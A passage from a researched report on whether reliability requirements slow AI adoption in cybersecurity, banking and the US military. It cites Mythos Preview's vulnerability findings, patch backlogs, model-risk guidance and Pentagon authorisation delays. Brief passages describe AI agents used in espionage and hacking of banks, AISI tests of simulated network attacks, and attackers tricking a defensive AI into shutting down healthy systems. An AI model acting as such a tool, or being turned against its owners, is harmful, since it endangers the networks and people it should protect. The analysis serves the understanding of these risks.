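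A review published three days later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), gives him some support. It separated finding vulnerabilities from writing exploits for them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

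The gain in finding vulnerabilities was less clear. The number of serious vulnerabilities published across 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

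Epoch AI concluded that the model raised fewer false alarms than its predecessors and judged severity better. This is partly because a model that can write a working exploit can use it to confirm that a flaw is real. The skill that makes the model dangerous therefore also saves time for defenders, who are short of people to check reports.

### The figures by November

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of its open-source work, which it last updated on 2 November.

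| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of reports with a patch doubled, but the number of unpatched reports tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. On an average day between the two dates, Anthropic's models produced about 91 new candidates, Anthropic reported about 21 to maintainers, and the maintainers patched about three.

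VulnCheck, a security company, reads the autumn figures more harshly. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings, instead of the dashboard. VulnCheck found only 217 entries marked as fixed, 15 more than in September. If 217 is right, maintainers have patched 4% of what Anthropic reported to them, not 12%. VulnCheck also counted 1,654 duplicates, which it took as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited in a queue.

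Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so the duplicates probably reflect wasted effort and don't show that anyone else found the bugs first. The German site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked VulnCheck's criticism against the dashboard and accepted only part of it. It adds that outsiders can measure only the open-source work. Fixes that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco make to their own products do not appear in the count. The public figures therefore cover what is probably the slowest part of the project.

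### Unreliable AI or too few people?

The queue for human review comes from a reliability requirement, because reviewers have to check whether candidates are real and new. By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates. Even if they had started only in April, reviewing the rest at the same pace would take about two and a half years, not counting the reports that Anthropic sends without review.

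Anthropic chose this requirement to protect maintainers, who were already receiving a flood of worthless AI-written bug reports. It has since relaxed the requirement. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) quotes the company's admission in October that it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". That month Anthropic launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a scan of their project and sort through the findings themselves. By November Anthropic had sent maintainers 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without an independent check.

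Someone still has to check the findings, though. By early November, curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and still had nine to judge. They confirmed a far smaller share than Anthropic's security firms, which confirmed 94.2% of reviewed findings as real. One reason may be that years of audits have left few real flaws in curl, so false alarms make up more of what a scanner finds there. The 94.2% also counts duplicates and real bugs that a maintainer would decline to fix.

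Even if every report were reliable, maintainers would still have thousands of patches to write. Michał Górny, a developer of the Gentoo version of Linux, explains in *The next circle of security hell* (2026) that maintainers have to work out how important each report is and whether a proposed fix is valid or would break something else. He also stresses that there is a limit to how much one person can do. In his account, fixes are delayed because reliability requires this work and there are too few people to do it.

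Organisations with paid staff do much better at fixing vulnerabilities. Anthropic's customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a disclosure process. In an earlier collaboration, Mozilla told Anthropic to send its findings in bulk without validating each one. Mozilla received 112 reports and fixed most of the reported problems in one release of its Firefox browser. It later fixed another 271 vulnerabilities in one release while testing Mythos Preview.

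A browser maker also has to avoid shipping broken updates, so the need for dependable patches can't explain why so many open-source projects are slower. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic has not said how many flaws its customers found but didn't fix. Still, a shortage of people seems to explain most of the delay in writing open-source patches, while doubts about the AI's accuracy explain most of the delay in reporting flaws to maintainers.

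### Weeks to patch, days to attack

A patch doesn't protect a system until someone installs it. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the credit-rating agency Moody's found a median time to patch of 87 days for vulnerabilities that attackers were known to exploit and 107 days for others. The data, from February 2026, cover flaws disclosed over the previous two years, so they predate Mythos Preview.

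Attackers often need far less time. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited between late 2024 and mid-2026. The first attack came within a day of the vulnerability's publication for 36% of them, within a week for another 27%, and within a month for another 22%. CrowdSec sells protection against such attacks, but its figures come from attempts against real servers.

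A larger dataset suggests a slower pace. *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) analysed 1,656 flaws in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The median time from publication to confirmed exploitation was 272 days, and only about 30% of the flaws were listed within a month. But the median is lengthened by confirmations that come long after the first attack, and by the many old flaws CISA added when it started the catalogue in 2021. Still, Heaton's finding that 47% of the flaws took more than a year to be confirmed as exploited shows that attackers keep profiting from flaws that owners never fixed, which they can do without AI.

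Both datasets leave out the vulnerabilities that nobody attacks, which are the great majority. In *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, Microsoft's analysis of real attacks, Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) found that exploitation is concentrated in a small, high-impact subset. Attackers had exploited two of the 442 published vulnerabilities that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. Defenders who can identify the dangerous vulnerabilities don't have to patch everything within a day, and a model that judges severity well helps identify them.

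For the few dangerous flaws, testing a patch before installing it is risky because the flaw stays open in the meantime. Suppose, with invented figures, that one update in 500 causes an outage costing $200,000, so installing an untested update costs $400 on average. Suppose also that an open flaw carries a 1 in 100,000 chance each day of a break-in costing $5 million, or $50 a day on average. Testing that catches the bad updates is then worthwhile if it takes less than eight days. If AI makes a break-in ten times as likely, each day of waiting costs $500, and testing is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 19 hours.

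AI may be shifting the advantage toward attackers. Open-source developers usually keep a flaw secret until a patch is ready. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that this secrecy now protects users less than it did, because AI agents can turn small public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. He concludes that projects have to write and release patches faster.

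### How much have attackers adopted AI?

There is much less evidence about attackers' use of AI, because they don't publish data on it. Much of what exists comes from AI companies, which can see misuse of their own models but not of anyone else's. In January 2025 Google's threat intelligence team reported that hackers were using its Gemini models to work faster, but had not gained new abilities from them. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed ten months later was a clear step beyond that. But in October 2026 Moody's knew of no publicly documented campaign by real attackers that matched what AI agents had done in the developers' own tests. It attributed this to high computing costs and restricted access to the best models, and expected both to be temporary.

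Tests of Mythos Preview show why a low success rate may not stop attackers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether the model can carry out an attack on a simulated network from start to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from its predecessors. Epoch AI notes that it succeeded in three out of ten attempts on one simulation that no earlier model had completed. A defender could not entrust a network to a tool that works 30% of the time, but an attacker who can retry quietly or move on to another victim could use one.

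Real networks may be harder to attack. Quinn reported that AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Lohn's point about exposure also applies here, because on a monitored network each of the seven failed attempts would give defenders a chance to catch the intruder.

The public record supports only part of the claim that attackers adopt AI faster. By late 2025, some attackers were using AI agents for most of an operation, with error rates that few companies would accept in their own systems. But nobody has measured how common this is, and successful attackers have good reason to hide it. The record also mostly covers hacking, which takes much more skill than fraud that relies on cloned voices and faked messages.

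### What defenders have that attackers lack

Defenders can get the best models first. Partners in Project Glasswing had Mythos Preview while the public did not, and in August 2026 Anthropic extended the approach to many more organisations. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) describes a service that scans customers' code with the newer Claude Mythos 5 and shows them the results, but doesn't let them use the model. Anthropic also put $35 million of usage credits towards open-source security.

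This head start is temporary. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls, trail the best models in hacking ability by four to seven months, according to AISI estimates cited by Moody's. The gap used to be six to ten months. On that estimate, the advantage defenders gained in April 2026 would have run out between August and November.

That head start is only just long enough. If maintainers patch a flaw within two weeks of its discovery and half of users install the patch within another 107 days, half of users are protected after about four months. If maintainers take the full 90 days, it takes about six and a half months. For flaws still waiting for review in November, most or all of the head start was gone.

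The value of a head start also depends on whether different models find the same flaws. Lohn imagines a strong defensive AI that has fixed a million flaws and a weak offensive AI that has found only a thousand. If each finds flaws at random from an enormous pool, the attacker probably has at least one that the defender missed. But if the stronger model finds every flaw the weaker one would, the attacker has none left to exploit.

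The evidence slightly favours the second picture. Epoch AI thinks earlier AI tools had already found nearly everything in curl that Mythos Preview could have found, though curl is unusually well audited. The startup AISLE says small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, but recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

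Defenders also have better data and more computing power in their own networks. They can record everything that enters the network and every program that runs on it, and analyse those records on machines as powerful as they can afford. An intruder has to work with the victim's computers or send data out, and either may lead to discovery. Lohn's example is a gigabyte of software, which a defender can easily scan for flaws but an intruder cannot scan or copy without that risk. This advantage disappears for open-source software, because attackers can download the code and study it on their own machines. Skilled attackers can also learn a network very well. Lohn quotes a former head of the US National Security Agency's hacking team, who said that his people put in the time to know a network better than those who designed it.

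AI can also write patches. Anthropic's scanning service suggests a fix for each flaw, but SecurityWeek reports that a person has to approve it before it is deployed, which limits the pace of patching.

### Which defensive tasks have to wait

Defenders can already use imperfect AI where a mistake only wastes a reviewer's time, provided they have the reviewers. They have to wait longest to use AI that acts on live systems by itself. Lohn warns that shutting down a program, wiping a computer and suspending a service are risky defensive actions. If an attacker can trick the defensive AI, the AI could do more damage than the attacker would have done alone.

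| Defensive task | Cost of an AI mistake | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning your own code for flaws | Time spent on false alarms | Very little |
| Confirming AI-written reports about other people's software | Maintainers waste time, or a real flaw waits | Doubts about accuracy, and too few reviewers |
| Writing patches | A new bug in the next release | Mostly too few maintainers |
| Installing patches | An outage | The need to test, and slow procedures |
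| Sorting alerts from a network | A missed intrusion | Doubts about accuracy, which human review partly answers |
| Responding to an intrusion without a person | Healthy systems go down, or an attacker takes over the tool | Doubts about accuracy and security |

Waiting for reliable AI is hardest on small organisations. A large bank or technology company already has people watching its network at all hours, and AI makes them faster even when they have to check its work. A small company or local water utility often has nobody on duty at night. Lohn expects such organisations to benefit substantially from AI that can investigate and respond to alerts on its own, but this use demands the most reliability.

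## Do reliability rules slow banks?

Banks are a useful test case because their regulators put the reliability requirement in writing. In 2011 US regulators described how a bank should check a model before relying on it. In April 2026 they replaced that guidance with a version that excludes generative AI, the kind that writes text or code. If the old rules were slowing banks' use of AI, finance should have lagged behind less regulated industries before the change and sped up after it.

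### What the 2011 guidance asked for

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, together published *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The guidance, known as SR 11-7 after the number of the Fed's letter, shaped *model risk management*, the rules and practices by which banks check, approve and monitor the models they use. It defines a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. For example, a credit model uses an applicant's income and debts to estimate how likely they are to default.

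A bank that followed the guidance would take such a model through these steps:

1. The bank lists the model in an inventory of all the models it uses, is developing or has recently retired.
2. The developers state the model's purpose, test it and document its limits.
3. Staff who did not build the model and will not use it check its conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design and choice of variables make sense given published research and industry practice.
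4. They compare its estimates with what actually happened, often by running it on a past period that the developers did not use. If it predicted that 3% of a group would default and 6% did, the bank may have to adjust or rebuild it.
5. Once the model is in use, the bank monitors whether customers, products or markets have changed, and reviews the model at least once a year.

The regulators wanted critics with enough competence, incentive and influence to get a model changed, and they applied the same standard to models bought from a vendor. Managers could still use a model that the bank could not test properly, for instance because it lacked data, as long as they knew about the gap and took precautions, such as restricting the model's use or relying on other models as well.

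### Why generative models fit badly

SR 11-7 covered only methods with quantitative output, and language models mostly produce text. Read literally, its definition of a model included a language model that scored loan applications but excluded the same system when it drafted letters to the applicants. Under a footnote, banks were to put methods outside the definition through "a rigorous control process", but SR 11-7 did not describe that process.

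Testing is harder too, because a generative model can answer the same question differently each time. If a credit model underestimates the income of self-employed people, it makes the same mistake every time, so once a tester has found it, the bank can correct the model or have staff handle those applicants. Now suppose a language model answers customers' questions correctly 97% of the time and its errors are random (the figures are invented). A tester who asks it 500 questions finds about 15 wrong answers. Asking the same questions again turns up about 15 more, almost all on different questions. The tester learns the error rate but not which questions to keep away from the model. Real models fall between these two cases, as GPT-5 did in METR's tests.

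The other steps also become harder. A bank can check a credit model's predictions against whether loans are repaid, but to check a model's summary of a contract, someone has to read the contract. A bank that rents a model from an AI company usually can't see what data trained it, which makes it hard to judge whether the model is conceptually sound. And annual reviews are too infrequent for a product that its developer replaces every few months.

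### What checks guard against

An unchecked change can lose a firm a lot of money, as it did at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong on 1 August 2012.

Knight had written new code for its order router, the program that sends customers' orders to the stock exchanges. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that stopped this function once an order was filled, and had not retested the function.

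When the market opened, the eighth server ran the old function on 212 small customer orders and kept sending new orders to fill them. Knight traded more than 397 million shares in about 45 minutes, and it lost over $460 million. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before trading began, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

SR 11-7 did not apply to this case because Knight was a broker and the fault lay in installing software, not in a statistical model. The SEC charged it under a separate rule on market access. But the loss shows why a financial firm might insist on checks even if no regulator did, and some checks cause very little delay. A second technician could have compared the eight servers in minutes, and an automatic limit on the firm's total position would have stopped the trading early. Knight had installed the code in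 stages over several days, but the trading programme that used it only started on 1 August, so the earlier stages could not reveal the problem.

### The change of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps most of the old steps but loosens them. The regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they no longer ask for a review every year. A bank with an urgent need can use a model before validation is finished if it takes precautions. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for not following the guidance, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices and breaches of the law.

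A footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks have to decide on suitable controls for these systems themselves. The regulators said in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice that announced the change, that they planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI.

*Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece in American Banker, describes the change as a move from fighting the risk of bad models to recognising the risk of not using models. The OCC had already moved in that direction in December 2025, when it warned that too little investment in new technology could harm banks' long-term performance, according to regreport.info's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025).

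Supervisors soon began to fill the gap. By June, examiners were asking about AI during routine examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, had published questions and risk categories for their examiners. By October, federal regulators were asking whether banks used Chinese-developed AI or let AI agents defend their networks, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to people familiar with the questioning cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

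On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI (OCC, 2026). It suggests that banks match their controls to the damage a failure could do, rather than to how advanced the system is. For example, a simple agent that can start payments may need tighter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

The framework imposes no new requirements, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). But it addresses much of the poor fit described above. Banks may adapt their testing to models whose answers vary and to models that vendors keep updating, and their monitoring may cover rare, serious failures as well as average performance.

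### Did adoption speed up?

Nobody has yet shown that it did. The Census Bureau surveys US businesses about AI every two weeks, but its analysis of the results by industry ends on 3 May, 16 days after the change. AI use in finance did not change significantly between December and then. Later figures would also be hard to interpret, because examiners started asking about AI within two months of the change. The old definition had left out many generative systems, so removing them from the guidance may have changed less than it seemed to.

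Some people argue that the lack of a rule also slows banks. If a bank doesn't know what its examiner will accept, it may build a system it later has to change or abandon, so waiting can be safer. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, another opinion piece, criticises the new guidance for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI by themselves. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a survey of 628 organisations in 151 jurisdictions, found that 69% of financial firms consider clearer regulatory guidance a top priority.

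But firms can want guidance without waiting for it. UK banks and insurers told their regulator in late 2025 that they saw no immediate need for AI-specific rules, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that US examiners have tools they can use without new rules. The next figures show that AI use in US finance more than doubled in a year while SR 11-7 was in force and its application to generative AI was unclear.

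The two arguments also make the thesis hard to test. If adoption doesn't rise after regulators drop a rule, the rule may never have slowed banks, or uncertainty may now be slowing them instead. Researchers can't tell which from adoption rates alone. They would need to compare similar banks under different supervisors, or ask banks which projects they postponed and why.

### Finance compared with other industries

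Finance uses AI more than most industries do. In early May 2026, 33.9% of finance and insurance firms used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The rate was 19.8% for all firms, about 14% in retail and 39.7% in the information industry, which includes software and media. Retailers face far fewer rules about models than banks do, so the type of work a firm does seems to matter more than how heavily it is regulated.

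*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve note, provides a closer comparison. At the end of 2025, about 30% of finance firms used AI, just behind professional services (law firms, consultants, engineers and others) at 33%. Among workers, 63% in finance and 62% in professional services said they used generative AI at work. Over the year to September 2025, adoption in finance grew by 127%, compared with a median of 76% across the five large industries Allen examined.

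Large banks do not look slow to adopt AI either. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues report that 50 to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance use AI. Among finance firms, the very large ones are the most likely to have had a full model risk department.

These surveys measure the handicap only crudely. A firm counts as a user whether AI approves its loans or just one employee drafts emails with it. The finance category also includes insurance agents and small advisers whom SR 11-7 never covered. The UK figures are higher but not comparable, because they come from 118 regulated firms and include older types of AI. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 75% of firms used AI, up from 58% in 2022, according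 to techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024). Foundation models, the large general models behind chatbots, made up 17% of the uses. Almost half of the firms using AI only partly understood it, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*.

### Office work and financial decisions

US survey data suggest that finance was well behind professional services in using AI for its products, but almost level once office work was counted. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services. It now asks about any business function, which includes office work. Allen's figures imply that on the narrow question about 17% of finance firms used AI in September 2025, compared with about 23% in professional services. On the broad question, the figures were 30% and 33%.

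We would expect that pattern if reliability requirements mostly affect lending, trading and payments, but it isn't strong evidence that they do. A law firm that drafts a contract with AI is producing its service, while a bank that drafts a memo with AI is not, so the narrow question may favour professional services for reasons unrelated to caution.

The Cambridge survey shows a similar split within finance. Among financial firms, 79% were at least piloting AI to automate internal processes and 75% were doing so for software engineering, compared with 57% for fraud detection and 54% for credit risk. Some of this difference is also unrelated to reliability, since a payments company that makes no loans needs no credit model. Firms also rely on older statistical models for much of their credit and fraud work, and SR 11-7 was written with such models in mind. Still, more than half of firms were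 using or piloting AI for fraud detection and credit risk, which suggests that formal checks don't keep AI out of important decisions.

Trading is an even clearer case. By 2012 automated systems carried out a large part of US share trading, where a single fault could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Firms managed this risk with position limits, monitoring and people who could shut a system down. Generative AI may be different because the harm from its errors is harder to limit. A firm can cap the size of a trading position whatever the algorithm does, but it can't set a similar cap on the harm from bad advice to a customer.

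AI is also commonly used under human supervision outside finance. Bonney and colleagues found that 66% of US firms using AI used it only to help staff with their tasks, not to replace any tasks.

### Lenders with fewer rules

Banks also compete with shadow banks, which are lenders that take no deposits and so avoid much of banking regulation. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru, 2018) found that shadow banks' share of new US home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015, and that online "fintech" lenders grew especially fast.

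The study used four events that increased the burden on traditional banks: higher capital requirements, stricter treatment of the rights to collect mortgage payments, lawsuits over mortgages, and the transfer of some lenders to a different supervisor. Each event affected some places more than others, depending on which banks lent there, so the study compared how lending changed across those places. Traditional banks cut lending more where the burden rose more, and shadow banks filled part of the gap.

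They built a model of the mortgage market in which borrowers choose between banks, fintech lenders and other shadow banks, and used it to estimate how much shadow banks would have grown without the extra regulation or without the new technology. By this estimate, regulation accounted for about 60% of the growth and technology for about 30%.

So regulation can move a large part of a market to less regulated rivals within eight years. But none of the four burdens was a rule about checking models, and holding more capital costs a bank far more than keeping a model inventory. The fintech lenders also charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more in interest, or about $450 a year on a $300,000 loan, so borrowers seem to have chosen them for convenience rather than price.

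Another difference, which matters more for AI, is that shadow banks sold most of the mortgages they made, largely to government-backed buyers. A lender that sells a loan passes on part of the loss if its model misjudged the borrower, so it can accept a less reliable model. It still bears some of the loss because buyers set their own standards and can return defective loans.

Fintech companies are ahead of traditional institutions in adopting AI, according to the Cambridge survey:

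| Share of respondents | Fintechs | Traditional institutions |
|---|---|---|
| At an advanced stage of AI adoption | 47% | 30% |
| Using or piloting AI agents | 57% | 45% |
| Using or piloting AI for customer support | 82% | 67% |
| Reporting higher profits from AI | 56% | 34% |
| Naming data availability and quality as a barrier | 34% | 49% |

This is the best evidence in finance that traditional institutions lag behind lightly regulated rivals in adopting AI, but it shows little about the cause. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance identifies staff preparation and investment as the main differences between the two groups. Traditional institutions also have more trouble with their data, and more of them keep their computing on their own premises or in a local cloud (39%, against 23% of fintechs). Most of these problems would remain even if AI were perfectly reliable, so they look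 more like ordinary slowness than the effect of a reliability requirement. The respondents were also not a random sample, and some fintechs are heavily regulated.

### Fraudsters

Fraudsters do not keep a model inventory or answer to an examiner, so the second claim of the thesis, that rivals avoid the requirement, clearly holds for them. The resulting cost to banks and their customers is much harder to estimate. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's internet crime centre for 2024, about a third more than for 2023, but this total covers all internet crime and does not separate out cases that involved AI.

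In a widely quoted forecast, the consulting firm Deloitte estimates that generative AI could push US fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027. The forecast starts from $12.3 billion in 2023, which is close to the total losses the FBI recorded that year, so the $40 billion is a projection of fraud in general, most of which would have happened without AI.

Attackers also use AI against banks. Anand and colleagues report that, according to CrowdStrike, a person in China probably used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Claude Code to hack South Korean banks.

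Rules about models probably explain little of the fraud. In many scams, the criminal persuades a customer or employee to send the money, as in the Arup case, and the bank's systems then carry out a genuine instruction. To prevent this, a bank has to notice that a real customer is being deceived.

The reliability threshold for that task can be very low. Suppose a false alarm costs a bank $5, for a message asking the customer to confirm a payment, and a correct alarm prevents a $2,000 loss (both figures are invented). By the earlier formula, the alarm is worthwhile if more than about one in 400 is correct, an even lower threshold than the fraudster's in the earlier example. The bank gains less if the customer bears the loss, and customers start ignoring warnings that are nearly always wrong. Still, a bank can use quite an unreliable model for this purpose, and the new guidance lets it do so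 before validation is complete if a new scam is spreading.

The required reliability is much higher when the AI acts alone. A model that freezes accounts may stop a thief within seconds, but a mistaken freeze can leave a customer unable to pay rent or wages. Criminals can also send thousands of small test payments to learn what triggers a freeze, and lose very little money on each failed attempt.

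## Do testing and procurement rules put careful militaries behind?

Armed forces have even stronger reasons than banks to check an AI system before relying on it, because its mistakes can kill civilians or their own troops. But their opponents may check less. In January 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to remove many of the department's own checks, because he thought slowness had become the greater danger. Whether he was right depends on which checks cause the delay and on how careful rival militaries are.

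### What a system has to pass

The process starts with a contract, in which officials choose a supplier and settle the price, permitted uses and data rights. Courtney (2026), a Navy officer, explains in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the army, navy and air force each developed their own way of buying AI because the department had no common guidance. The army mostly buys AI as part of specific vehicles or aircraft, so several offices may pay for similar tools. Companies also need a security clearance to work on secret projects, and Anthropic's took 18 months, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

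The system then needs an *authority to operate*, a certificate that it is secure enough to run on a government network. An army system certified for office computers needs a separate assessment before soldiers can use it in the field.

*Test and evaluation* is how the military establishes that a system works, before and after fielding it. A Pentagon manual requires the government's test data to be independent of the data that trained the model, because a model can score well on examples it has already seen. Each service decides how much evidence is enough. In Courtney's example, the Air Force has certified an AI that predicts engine faults, and the Navy wants to adapt it for ship turbines. The Navy's testers start again and don't have to read the Air Force's results.

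Some weapons also need a review under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It covers weapons that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action. The directive does not ban these weapons, but commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and senior officials must approve most of the weapons before development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as supervised guns that protect a ship from incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in an emergency. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, reports that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, so officials may also disagree about which systems need the review.

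### Which step takes longest?

Getting an authority to operate is the slowest step for which we have general figures. Courtney puts it at three to six months or longer in all three services. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, say a single authorisation can take 12 to 18 months, and cite a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers in which nobody reported less than six months. The estimates may differ because Courtney describes routine cases and Kane and Chaudhry describe slow ones. A system certified for one service often has to repeat the whole review for another.

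| Step | What it checks | Reported time | Would a perfectly reliable model end the delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company clearance | Whether the supplier can handle secrets | 18 months for Anthropic | No |
| Contracting | Price, permitted uses, rights to data | No general figure | No |
| Authority to operate | Whether the software endangers the network | 3 to 18 months | Mostly not |
| Test and evaluation | Whether the system works | No general figure | Mostly |
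| Review under Directive 3000.09 | Whether people keep enough control of a weapon | No general figure | Partly |

An authority to operate protects the network from intruders, which is a real safety concern, but it doesn't show that a model gives correct answers. Even a model that never made a mistake would have to wait for one. As with a bank's approval of a model, the developer may replace the version under review before the wait is over.

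Testing seems to delay AI less, partly because the Pentagon does little of it. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the office that oversees operational testing roughly in half, and the office has since stopped overseeing nearly 100 programmes. For general-purpose models, the department relies on tests that the suppliers provide. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* also argues that the Pentagon has no standard, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI.

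The weapons review can't explain much of the delay either. Most military AI summarises documents, predicts when equipment will need repair or recommends targets to a person, so it never goes through that review.

### The January 2026 memorandum

In his strategy memorandum of 9 January (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth treated these steps as a single problem. Under the heading "Wartime Approach to Blockers", he listed authorities to operate, test and evaluation, certification, contracting and hiring among the barriers to rapid fielding. He created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute and pass other obstacles up for immediate decision.

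He also ordered officials to arrange for suppliers' latest models to reach US forces within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. Within 180 days, every contract for AI services was to allow "any lawful use". Seven priority projects, including AI agents for managing battles and a chatbot platform for three million staff, had six months to produce a first demonstration.

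He argued that military AI is a race won by the side that learns faster. Models improve so quickly that a force using last year's model gives up much of its advantage, and troops who try new tools in the field can report problems within days. He concluded that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

METR's measurements give this argument some support. Even at the slower of its two recent doubling times, the length of task that the best models can complete grows about sevenfold in a year. A force that waits a year for authorisation would field a model far behind the best available, while a 30-day wait would reduce the length of task its model can complete by only about a sixth. But a more capable model is not necessarily more reliable, and Hegseth offered no estimate of what the waived checks would have caught. He ordered measures of deployment speed,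 usage and mission impact, but not of error rates.

A 30-day deadline still leaves time for some testing. A military tester with staff, computing power and labelled data ready could match METR's one to two weeks per model for many tasks, but the Pentagon is short of all three. Testing how a model's advice affects a tired officer would take longer.

### NSPM-11 and what followed

On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security. The memorandum directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to give staff the most advanced models without delay. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first.

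The memorandum still requires agencies to make sure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines reliability as performing as required without failure under given conditions. Trump gave officials 120 days to draw up standard testing methods for national security AI, which could spare one service from repeating another's tests. He also gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the update could radically change how the United States uses AI in war.

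Kane and Chaudhry welcome the testing methods but point out that Trump provided no money for them. They report that by August the department had missed its July deadline for demonstrating the seven priority projects and had said nothing about their status. Congress had authorised a testing sandbox, a team to evaluate models and a committee to oversee AI, but the deadlines for all three had passed and the department had set up none of them.

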